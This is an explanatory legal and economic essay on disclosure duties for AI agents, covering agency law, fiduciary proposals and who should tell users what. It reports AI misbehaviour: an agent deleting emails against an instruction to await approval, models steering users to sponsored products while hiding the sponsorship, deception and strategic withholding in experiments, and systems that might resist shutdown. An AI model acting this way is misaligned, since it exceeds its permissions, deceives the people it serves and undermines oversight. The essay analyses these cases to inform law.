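# Disclosure Duties for AI Agents: Who Must Tell Whom What, and How to Check It

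## AI agents, principals and the duty to disclose

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes a goal, chooses steps towards it and acts through tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a company's database. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for. A principal delegates a task in order to stop attending to it, so they seldom see everything the agent does and may miss something important, such as a cheaper offer the agent passed over or an instruction it broke. Human agents such as brokers, lawyers and estate agents raise the same problem. The common law partly addresses this problem with a duty of disclosure, a legal duty to give someone specified facts without being asked. Legislators, companies and courts now have to work out whether AI agents call for a similar duty and who could bear it.

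### How an AI agent works, and who stands behind it

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, the model can write a travel itinerary but cannot book the trip. Engineers add the missing abilities with other software, called scaffolding. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, sorts these additions into planning, memory and tool use. Planning means that the model breaks a large task into smaller ones. Memory is storage outside the model from which the agent can retrieve information later. Tools connect the model to other programs, so that its text can trigger a search, a database lookup or, if the user has supplied the right credentials, a payment.

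Suppose a user wants a record player for under $500. The scaffolding sends the model this request, along with any standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model produces text that calls for a search. The scaffolding runs the search, adds the results to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next step, such as opening a listing or comparing two prices. This cycle repeats until the model makes a purchase or decides to stop, so a user who reads only the first and last messages doesn't see the steps in between. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the same loop more abstractly: the agent maps inputs from its environment to actions, the actions may change the environment, and the change becomes the next input.

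The word "agent" can also suggest a single thing, but one AI agent is often a group of running copies based on more than one model (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). Kolt describes an early agent, AutoGPT, that could create other agents to help with its task. If one copy searches and another makes the purchase, the copy that writes the final message may never receive the fact the principal needs.

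The developer trains the model or builds the agent, the deployer puts it to work or offers it to users, and the user sets the task. One firm may fill more than one of these roles. All three can give the agent instructions, and the user may never see those from the other two. Companies routinely place a block of text, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. Riedl and Desai report that OpenAI's published specification of February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions first, the application developer's second and the user's third.

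Riedl and Desai show how this can go wrong with a purchase like the record player. The agent finds the item at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that deploys the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user gets the right item within budget and has no reason to complain. This is a conflict of interest because whoever controls the agent gains from acting against the principal. The case is hypothetical, but a system prompt would be enough to cause it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside the user's. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them, and that lawyers should adapt it rather than abandon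 it.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists use "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. In Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the agent is anyone who chooses an action that affects both their own welfare and someone else's, and that other person is the principal. The relation becomes a problem when the two have unequal information. Arrow distinguishes two forms of this problem.

With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. The principal also cannot reliably infer it from the outcome, because the agent's action only shifts the odds of a good result and chance does the rest. Arrow's standard example is the doctor, whose diligence the patient cannot check.

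With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not. The principal may see the agent's action and still be unable to judge whether it was the right one. In the case of the $450 purchase, the principal can see the receipt but not the $425 listing.

An agent's private knowledge costs the principal money even when nobody lies. Arrow's example is a utility that cannot tell heavy users from light ones. The utility is the principal, and its customers are the agents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small package is worth $4 above cost to a light user and $7 to a heavy one, and that a large package is worth $10 above cost to a heavy user. A utility that could identify heavy users would charge them a $10 markup on the large package. Without that information, it can charge them at most $7, because a heavy user could instead buy the small package at a $4 markup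 and come out $3 ahead. The heavy user's private knowledge therefore costs the utility $3. A duty to disclose is meant to get the principal such information without paying for it, which works only if someone can enforce the duty.

Kolt divides the problem into before and after delegation. Before delegation, a firm may not know whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised business task, much as an employer knows less about a candidate's abilities than the candidate does. Afterwards, the firm may not know whether the agent did the job well or used acceptable means. This division only partly matches Arrow's, because his hidden information can also arise during the work. A duty to disclose only when the user signs up would cover the agent's known limits but not the $425 listing.

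What all this costs has a standard breakdown. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define agency costs as a sum:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and controlling the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, or on ensuring compensation if the guarantee fails. The residual loss is the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. Jensen and Meckling hold that nobody can generally remove that difference at zero cost, so a disclosure duty should aim to reduce the total of all three. A user who spends an hour reading records to recover $25 has probably increased that total.

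Economists usually recommend paying agents in a way that makes good work profitable. Kolt argues that this works poorly for AI agents because they do not value money by default, and making them value it would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which incentives do little to fix. This second point is weakened by experiments, which Kolt also cites, in which AI systems deceived people or strategically withheld information. Whether the agent is incompetent or deceptive, the principal lacks information. Incentives can still influence developers and deployers, which respond to money and reputation as other firms do.

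### The law of agency in outline

The usual American starting point for defining legal agency is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a systematic statement of the common law that courts often consult. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives its official text. Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person shows assent that another "shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other, the legal agent, agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent must put the principal's interests first.

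DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, note that many people who provide services are not legal agents, and that the legal definition need not cover everything called an "agent" in commerce. On the prevailing view, software does not meet the legal definition, so the duties below do not bind AI agents directly. They can serve as a model for a duty that some person or firm would have to owe.

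An agent's power to commit the principal depends on authority. Actual authority (§ 2.01) exists when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. It also covers details the principal left open. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who must send a document overnight for up to $100 and may reasonably choose the courier. If the agent spends $150 without authority, the agent must pay the extra $50. Apparent authority (§ 2.03) depends on what the third party believes, meaning anyone the agent deals with on the principal's behalf. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal did, such as giving the agent the title of vice-president and a matching business card.

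Four duties run from the agent to the principal:

- **Loyalty:** the agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship (§ 8.01).
- **Care:** the agent must act reasonably and avoid negligence, as the open textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* puts it.
- **Obedience:** the agent must stay within actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions (§ 8.09).
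- **Disclosure:** the agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on material facts, which are facts that bear on the agent's duties or would matter to the principal's decisions (§ 8.11).

The duty of disclosure matters more than its place in the list suggests, because the duty of loyalty depends on it. Under § 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but the consent counts only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts. A human purchasing agent who stood to earn a commission from the more expensive seller could keep it only after telling the principal and getting agreement. The principal also needs the facts because, as DeMott and Tan explain, the law generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows in dealings with third parties, a rule called imputation. A principal may therefore be held accountable for facts the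 agent never passed on.

These duties already apply in ordinary trades such as real estate. The California Department of Real Estate, in guidance for licensees, lists full disclosure of all material facts alongside loyalty, confidentiality and care. The department adds that alleged negligence, misrepresentation and breach of fiduciary duty account for a significant share of the claims made to licensees' insurers.

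### Disclosure, monitoring and three audiences

The gap in information narrows when the better-informed party discloses what it knows or when the principal monitors that party. An AI agent's own statement about what it did (a self-report) is a form of disclosure. The principal can monitor the agent by reading a log, the record of actions that the surrounding software keeps.

A principal can monitor an agent without relying on the agent's candour, but monitoring takes time and skill, and the principal may have delegated because they lacked both. Kolt expects AI agents to make monitoring harder, since they can act at a speed and scale that no human supervisor can match. Disclosure shifts the work to the party that already has the facts, but that party may also have a reason to hide them. In practice people combine monitoring and disclosure. Jensen and Meckling say their theory helps explain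 why managers voluntarily give accounts to shareholders and creditors, then hire independent auditors to vouch for the accounts.

A disclosure duty must also specify who is to be told, and there are three candidates. The principal wants to know whether the agent did the task properly and for whose benefit. A third party wants to know whom it is dealing with; a seller, as Riedl and Desai point out, has to judge whether the real buyer can pay. A public authority such as a regulator has an interest in serious failures that recur across many users, each of whom sees only their own case. Disclosure that helps one of these parties may harm another. Revealing the user's $500 ceiling, for example, would help the seller but could hurt the user, and § 8.05 forbids a legal agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes.

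### Written reasoning

AI agents produce one kind of evidence that has no real counterpart among employees. Many models write out intermediate text, called written reasoning or chain of thought, while working towards an answer or an action. Kolt describes this as a planning method in which agents instruct themselves to think "step-by-step", and notes that newer models reason far better because they use more computation at this stage. In the record-player case, the agent might write that the $425 offer is cheaper but that the instructions favour the other seller.

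An employer who asks a human buyer about such a choice gets an explanation composed afterwards for the employer. An AI agent can write its reasoning before it acts, and the software can keep all of it. A principal might therefore be able to read why the agent acted as well as what it did, but experiments are needed to test whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it states the factors that produced the action. *AI Agents are not ready* raises a more basic objection, that disclosure requires a capacity for introspection which AI agents lack. The objection is strongest against a duty to give reasons. But much of what a principal needs, such as the offers the search returned, the text of the system prompt and the payment, exists as ordinary data outside the model. A deployer that keeps this data can disclose it without any introspection by the agent.

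### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone drafting a disclosure duty for AI agents has to answer the questions below. They are in this order because the earlier answers limit the later ones. For example, a duty on the deployer can cover only facts that the deployer is able to get.

1. Which person or firm owes the duty, given that the software cannot?
2. Which facts must the principal receive, and at what point in the task?
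3. How can developers and deployers get an agent to report its own conduct, including its breaches?
4. How far can a reader rely on the model's written reasoning?
5. Which logs and audits would expose a false or incomplete report?
6. When must third parties learn that they are dealing with an AI agent, and on whose behalf it acts?
7. Which failures must a company report to a public authority, and how soon?
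8. Who bears the loss, and what other legal consequences follow, when disclosure fails?

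## Deciding who owes the duty

A duty to disclose does little good unless it falls on someone who can get the facts and who stands to lose by withholding them. Scholars have proposed three ways to assign responsibility for AI agents. Some would impose legal duties on the AI system itself. Others regard the system as a tool, so that only the people who use it are responsible for what it does. A third group would make the companies that build and offer AI agents fiduciaries of their users.

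*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a case from February 2026. A security researcher at Meta AI reported that her AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can install and run themselves, usually with a language model from another company. Kolt notes that a legal agent must disclose its own breaches, so a human assistant who did the same would have had to tell her. It is much less clear who, if anyone, had to tell her when the assistant was an AI agent.

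### The AI system itself

American law currently rules this answer out. An official comment to § 1.04 of the Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The sentence begins with "at present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for a different rule as the technology advances. Some scholars think the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law as a guide to the problems that delegation creates, but leaves open whether the doctrine binds software.

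O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, go further. They want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", meaning entities that can act in their own right and owe legal duties, whether or not they have any rights. They argue that rights and duties don't have to go together. The law already protects rivers and human corpses, which owe nobody anything, so an entity with duties and no rights is at least coherent. In their view, an entity can bear a duty if it can reason about the law and change its conduct accordingly, and current models have some of that ability. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

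O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the law once gave enslaved people duties without rights, an ugly precedent that they reject as a model. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a more usable parallel in Spanish law, which recognises "entities without legal personality".

Like many duties, disclosure also depends on a state of mind, since nobody can disclose a fact they don't know. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law could define many mental states by their function. An intention, for instance, is largely a disposition to take steps that further some end. One could treat knowledge the same way and say that an agent "knows" about the $425 record player if the listing reached the model and could have affected its next step. A court could check that without deciding whether software has a mind.

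Enforcement is harder. Kolt finds each of the usual sanctions less effective against software. A principal can dismiss a bad human agent, but switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and some systems might resist. Fines fail for the same reason as financial rewards, and prison and disgrace are no more effective. Engineers could try to build in a concern for freedom, but an agent that had one would have a reason to resist being switched off. However, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software architecture controls some of these risks better than the law controls a human agent.

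O'Keefe and colleagues would place the enforceable duty on people and firms, though, rather than rely on punishing software. Developers and principals would have to ensure that their agents follow the law, and in high-stakes settings such as government, a deployer would have to demonstrate that an agent does so before using it.

The best reason to put a duty on the software as well is that it supplies a standard for judging the agent's conduct. An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was wrongful. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the same reasoning cannot make an AI agent's principal liable unless a court can call the agent's own conduct wrongful. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, and in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns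 that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

None of this requires making AI agents legal persons. Gervais and Nay conclude in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the law can give legal effect to what an AI system does while keeping humans responsible for it. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan calls personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. A company's duty to disclose likewise works because an officer has to sign the document, and granting personhood to an AI agent would not produce such an officer.

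This answer would do little for an ordinary user, as the case of the deleted emails shows. The agent broke an instruction, but O'Keefe and colleagues care most about central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they are unsure how far beyond these an agent's duties should go. Legislators would have to add a duty to tell users when an agent breaks an instruction. Even then, the researcher would need to find a person or company to hold to that duty.

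### The user or deployer of a tool

Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement (Third) as its sole Reporter, defends the existing rule in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". On this view, the tool's complexity and its ability to run unattended make no legal difference. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the article and largely agrees with it.

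On Mik's account, software fails the legal definition of an agent for several reasons. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, and software is not a person. Mik adds that legal capacity comes from a legislature's decision and cannot emerge from computing power. An agent also needs its own assets because it is liable for losses it causes. DeMott warns against borrowing agency law piecemeal, because the parts bring legal consequences with them, such as treating whatever the software "knows" as known to its principal.

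The tool view is attractive because nobody can escape responsibility by blaming the machine. Air Canada tried to after a chatbot on its website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. When Moffatt claimed the difference, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind the courts, but it is hard to fault the reasoning that a company is responsible for false information it publishes, whichever page or program displays it.

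California has put a similar idea into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. AB 316 does not require anyone to disclose anything to users.

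DeMott does see some use for agency doctrine here. If a business presents a software tool as able to deal on its behalf, apparent authority could let third parties hold the business liable. Mik doubts this is needed. A customer of an online shop probably does not think of the shop and its bot as separate parties, and if the bot is a tool, the shop is liable for using it anyway.

The tool view is much less help to the person who relies on the agent than to a third party deciding whom to sue or hold to a contract. Air Canada's customer was such a third party, since he had delegated nothing to the chatbot. Someone who sends an agent shopping wants to know who must tell them about the cheaper listing. Calling the agent a tool does not settle that, because two parties are using it. The user uses it to buy a record player, and the deployer uses it to serve the user and perhaps to favour a seller.

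Product law fills a small part of this gap. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings can govern cases of pure tool use. Yao separates these from cases where a person and a system plan together or the system goes off course on its own, in which the user may not have fully chosen the harm and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. A warning is a form of disclosure, but it comes before use and describes what might go wrong, so it cannot include what the agent later does, such as deleting forty emails.

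Under the tool view, the Meta researcher would bear the loss unless she could show a defect or an inadequate warning. She installed the agent herself, so she was both user and deployer, and there was no separate deployer to owe her an account. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that OpenClaw's designers built it without safety guardrails, which might help her case. But people who give software away may have neither a contract with her nor the money to pay damages.

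### Developers and deployers as fiduciaries

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, propose putting the duty on both the company that trained the underlying model and the company that offers the agent. They would classify both as fiduciaries of the user, at least in high-stakes consumer settings. They reject a duty on the software itself because it has no legal personality, so nobody could enforce the duty, and no assets, so nobody could collect a judgment.

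They worry that companies will use agents against the people who rely on them. There is some evidence that models comply. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites tests by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which 23 language models recommended products. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship from users. They did so mainly through omission and slanted presentation rather than outright lies, so a user would have had little reason to be suspicious.

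The proposed duty of loyalty has at least four parts:

- Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
- They must not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They may use the data they collect through the agent only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
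- They must get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

Only the requirement on commercial relationships is a duty to disclose. Genasci Smith and colleagues think that disclosure alone would not protect users, because it works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. That seems right for a notice at sign-up, but it is less convincing as a reason to treat disclosure as secondary. It is very hard for users to enforce a company's promise not to steer them without knowing what the agent passed over, and Genasci Smith and colleagues also note that users typically wouldn't see breaches and would each lose only a little from them.

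The proposed fiduciary duty covers a developer or deployer only when an agent under its control acts with a user's delegated authority, and only within that delegation. It is modeled on the federal pensions statute of 1974, which makes someone a fiduciary "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. The duty would apply first in sectors such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist.

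They also think Congress must act, because the common law probably won't impose the duty on its own. Legal agency requires control, and a user does not control the company behind an AI agent the way an employer controls an employee. A pending case suggests that the common law may extend further, at least for business customers.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. American employment law covers "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed with his claim that the screening had an unlawful disparate impact. On the facts he alleged,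 the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the later proceedings. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In March 2026 Workday was seeking permission to appeal early, and Mobley filed a third amended complaint. The rulings so far concern Mobley's allegations and do not establish that Workday discriminated.

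In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is Workday, the company, not its software. The difficulty that Genasci Smith and colleagues raise applies here, because an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang answers that, under the Restatement, a principal who never exercises a right of control still has it. Chang argues that employers have enough control because they can end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions.

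If courts accepted that argument outside discrimination law, a vendor like Workday would owe its customers a legal agent's duties, including the duty to pass on material facts. It might have to tell an employer that the software was rejecting older applicants at an unusual rate. This extrapolates from *Mobley*, which concerns what the vendor owes to applicants under statutes that expressly mention agents. The argument also fits consumers poorly, because they have the fewest means of control. Someone with a shopping assistant on their phone can change the settings or cancel, but they can't audit the company that runs it. The case for a statute is therefore strongest for consumers.

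The fiduciary answer does little for the Meta researcher. The developers of OpenClaw did not run her copy, and the company that trained the model would not normally be watching her inbox, so it is doubtful that either controlled the agent. An email assistant would also fall outside the sectors where the paper proposes to start. If she had subscribed to the same agent as a hosted service, the hosting company would have controlled it and had a record of the deletions, making that company the obvious party to tell her. The paper also proposes that developers and deployers of consumer agents report adverse incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). This fits her case, as the paper gives the deletion of emails against instructions as an example.

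### When four parties steer one agent

All three answers face an objection from Cheong and colleagues. Agency law treats each relationship as one between a single principal and a single agent, even when a legal agent appoints a subagent. An AI agent doesn't fit this structure because at least four parties shape its behaviour: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the company that builds the agent around it, and the user. The user has no contract with most of these companies.

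AI agents also differ from human brokers in how others can influence them. An outsider can bribe or persuade a human broker but can't rewrite the broker's reasoning, whereas a model's trainer forms the model's reasoning directly. Strangers can also interfere through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

The objection most weakens the idea that the AI system itself should owe the duty. A duty of loyalty or disclosure must be owed to someone, and it is unclear who that is when a system takes instructions from four sources. Cheong and colleagues add that undivided loyalty to the user could be dangerous, since such an agent would ignore its provider's safety limits. Law-following AI avoids part of this problem, because a rule against fraud binds an agent whoever its principal is. But a rule that an agent must keep its principal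 informed still requires knowing who the principal is.

The tool view does not require a pair, but it faces the same difficulty as a problem of proof. Cheong and colleagues observe that the same harmful output might result from careless testing, a known risk that a company chose to take, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse, and these look alike from outside. An injured person may know that somebody misused a tool but be unable to show which of several companies did.

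The objection to the fiduciary proposal shows that no single company is *the* agent, but that doesn't rule out a company owing a duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues name both developers and deployers but say little about how to divide the work between them, which is a real weakness. A company that trains a model may have no way to find out, and so can't disclose, that a travel site three contracts away earns a commission on certain hotels.

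Cheong and colleagues themselves point towards a way round this. Legislators have long dealt with crowded relationships by giving different parties different duties. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, broker-dealers and custodians, and the European Union's AI Act sets separate obligations for providers, deployers and distributors of AI systems. A statute can do the same for disclosure if it follows the facts. Each party steers the agent by different means, and so it tends to hold different information:

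| Party | How it steers the agent | What it is best placed to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Model trainer | Training | Known weaknesses and test results |
| Model host | Rules for running the model | Which version ran, and under what limits |
| Builder of the agent | System prompt, tools and other software | Standing instructions and records of actions |
| User | The request | The goal, the budget and any permissions |

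Kolt proposes a compatible test for liability, based on which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to put it right. Kolt counts access to information, such as safety test results, as part of the ability to prevent harm. For disclosure, this favours making the deployer responsible for informing the user. The user can identify the deployer, usually has a contract with it, and shouldn't have to trace a supply chain to learn why an agent bought the more expensive record player. The trainer, host and builder would then have to give the deployer the facts that only they have.

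Under this arrangement, a deployer may be a small firm with little power to get test results from a large developer, so the developer's duty to pass facts along has to be set by law and not only by contract. The arrangement also leaves out people who deploy an agent for themselves, like the Meta researcher. For them, the only workable duties are those on whoever supplies the parts, and these can cover known weaknesses but not what happened on a particular day.

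### How less control can mean less liability

Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Employers are held liable far more readily for employees, whose manner of working they control, than for independent contractors. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that if courts applied this rule to AI agents, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs.

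Suppose two companies offer the same shopping agent. One has staff check every purchase above $200 and can block it. The other saves money by letting the agent run unattended. If liability depends on the control each company actually exercises, the first company can be held liable when something goes wrong, while the second can say it had no part in the decision. That excuse sounds more plausible the more autonomous the agent is. A similar problem arises if a company must disclose only what it knows, because the cheapest way to comply is then to keep no records and avoid learning what the agent does.

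The law already has several ways out:

- Section 7.05 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, so a lack of supervision can itself be the wrong.
- On Chang's reading of the Restatement, a right of control counts even if the principal never uses it.
- AB 316 stops a defendant in California from pleading the system's autonomy.
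- The duty of disclosure in § 8.11 extends to facts that the agent should know.

A drafter can adopt the last of these almost unchanged by making a deployer responsible for the facts it would have had if it had kept reasonable records.

These repairs are limited because negligence under § 7.05 covers only foreseeable harm, and AB 316 still lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. The requirement also helps companies that test their agents less, since they can more honestly say that they did not foresee the harm.

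Kolt also notes a related problem with the standard of care. Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, which seems sensible for an AI agent built for medicine or law, but this might deter the best-resourced developers from building specialised agents and leave that work to firms that do it less safely. A fiduciary duty confined to healthcare and finance could have a similar effect, because a developer might prefer to sell a general-purpose assistant and let people ask it about their pensions. Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal would be more robust if the duty depended on what the agent does for the user, not on how the company markets it.

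### What American legislators have proposed

Congress has not yet chosen among these answers. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Stanciuc, summarising a Bloomberg report, sees a weakness in this approach because current law does not make clear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is to blame for a rogue agent.

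A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. That would remove the advantage of not looking for risks, because a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that it had no reason to expect the harm. As Stanciuc describes them, both measures concern liability for damage, so a user who never learns of the damage cannot use either.

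Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closer to the fiduciary answer. It would have providers of AI agents register with the FTC and would prohibit conduct that benefits the provider's agent to the user's detriment. The Act was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote about it in August 2026.

In the meantime, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under its general powers. Its AI cases from 2024 mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do, such as DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI lawyer. The agency's Endorsement Guidelines are more relevant because they call for disclosing connections that might materially affect an endorsement's credibility, and a commission from the seller of a $450 record player looks like such a connection. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory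 apply to AI agents, but it is uncertain whether regulators will enforce them when an agent makes the purchase without showing the consumer a recommendation.

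## Defining what the principal must be told

A disclosure duty has to pick out the facts worth the user's attention. A shopping agent may open dozens of pages and discard nearly everything it finds, and a user who received all of it would have to do the shopping again. The common law has a short rule for selecting what human agents must disclose, and most of it suits a deployer reporting on an AI agent's work. But a drafter has to be more specific than the common law about which events require a message and when to send it.

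### The elements of § 8.11

Under § 8.11 of the Restatement, a legal agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal a fact when all of these conditions hold:

- The agent knows the fact, has reason to know it or should know it.
- The agent has reason to know that the principal would want the fact, or the fact is material to the agent's duties.
- The agent can pass the fact on without breaching a superior duty to someone else.

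A "reasonable effort" to inform someone can fail. A broker who phones, gets no answer and leaves a message has probably done enough. Software makes sending messages almost effortless, so a deployer could claim to have made a reasonable effort by filling a page that nobody opens. A sensible standard would be whether the user was likely to see the message while they could still act on it.

The words "should know" matter most when an agent's tools are limited. Suppose the deployer's search tool covers only shops that pay to be listed. If another shop sells a record player for $425, the model never receives that listing, so the agent doesn't know about it on any view of what software can know. But the deployer knows how it built the tool, and the user would want to know that the agent searched only paying shops.

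A fact can require disclosure because the principal would want to know it, even if it has no bearing on the task. A user who has mentioned avoiding a certain manufacturer would want to know that the record player is a rebranded product of that company, even if the price and quality are fine. The principal can also narrow the duty. "Anything under $500 will do, don't bother me with alternatives" probably excuses the deployer from mentioning a cheaper offer. It is much less likely to excuse silence about a payment from the seller, because the user had no reason to think there was one.

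Deployers could easily abuse the exception for duties to others. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) discusses *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood* (2005), an English case in which a firm of solicitors acted for both sides in the sale of a development site. The firm did not tell the seller that it had lent the buyer the entire deposit, or that the buyer had recently left prison after a fraud conviction. Telling the seller would have breached the firm's duty to the buyer, even though the conviction was on public record. The House of Lords still held the firm liable to the seller, because the firm had chosen to take on two duties it couldn't both perform.

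A deployer that promises a seller to keep their commission arrangement confidential has put itself in much the same position. A statute should say that such a promise does not count as a superior duty. Other duties should count for more. For example, if an agent working for one user learns that a second user is bidding on the same flat, the deployer shouldn't tell the first user the second user's bid.

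Section 8.12 adds a duty to keep and provide accounts of money and property that the agent receives or pays out for the principal. For an AI agent, this would cover purchases, refunds and credits, and it should also cover any running costs the user pays. Cheong and colleagues cite research by Bai and colleagues in which the amount of text a model processed, which largely determines the bill, varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same coding task. The models' predictions of their own usage were also too low. A duty to estimate the cost in advance would therefore produce unreliable numbers, and a running total with an alert at a limit the user sets would be more useful.

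### Secret profits and consent

Two of the duties of loyalty work largely as disclosure rules, because the principal can waive them after learning the facts. Section 8.02 forbids a legal agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, and Section 8.03 from dealing with the principal as an opposing party or on behalf of one. In Riedl and Desai's example of a secret profit, an agent sent to buy widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference.

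A principal can be the victim of a secret profit and still feel well served. In 1926 Warren Seavey, a law professor in Nebraska, offered $500 more for a house than the lowest price its owner would accept. The estate agent took Seavey's money, gave the owner her minimum and kept the $500. Seavey got the house he wanted at the price he had offered. DeMott points out that if the agent was acting for Seavey, he should have disclosed the owner's minimum, and Seavey would probably have offered less. If the agent was acting for the owner, he should have told her about the higher offer.

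The rule applies even when everyone wants the same result. DeMott quotes an illustration from the Restatement in which a racehorse owner pays a jockey $500 to ride, and a gambler secretly promises the jockey $5,000 if the horse wins. The owner also wants to win, but might not want the horse pushed so hard that it does badly in later races. By the same reasoning, a deployer should disclose a seller's commission even when that seller is the cheapest, because the commission could still affect which shops the agent searches or how it reads an ambiguous request.

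Section 8.03 becomes relevant when a deployer also sells goods. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe Alexa for Shopping, an agent that Amazon launched in May 2026. It uses a customer's shopping history to recommend and buy products. They report that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

Many deployers will try to get consent in their sign-up terms. DeMott notes that open-ended advance consent to disloyal conduct is not effective. The Restatement does accept advance consent to a specified type of transaction that the parties can expect in the ordinary course. By that test, "we may receive payments from partners" looks too vague, while "we earn 4% when you book a hotel through us" might be enough for hotel bookings.

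These rules bind only legal agents, and AI companies do not usually accept that role. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None expressly accepted duties of loyalty or disclosure, and all used warnings and liability limits to make users bear the risk of relying on the product. Until companies change their terms or a legislature makes them fiduciaries, users can't count on these rules.

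### Whether an agent must confess

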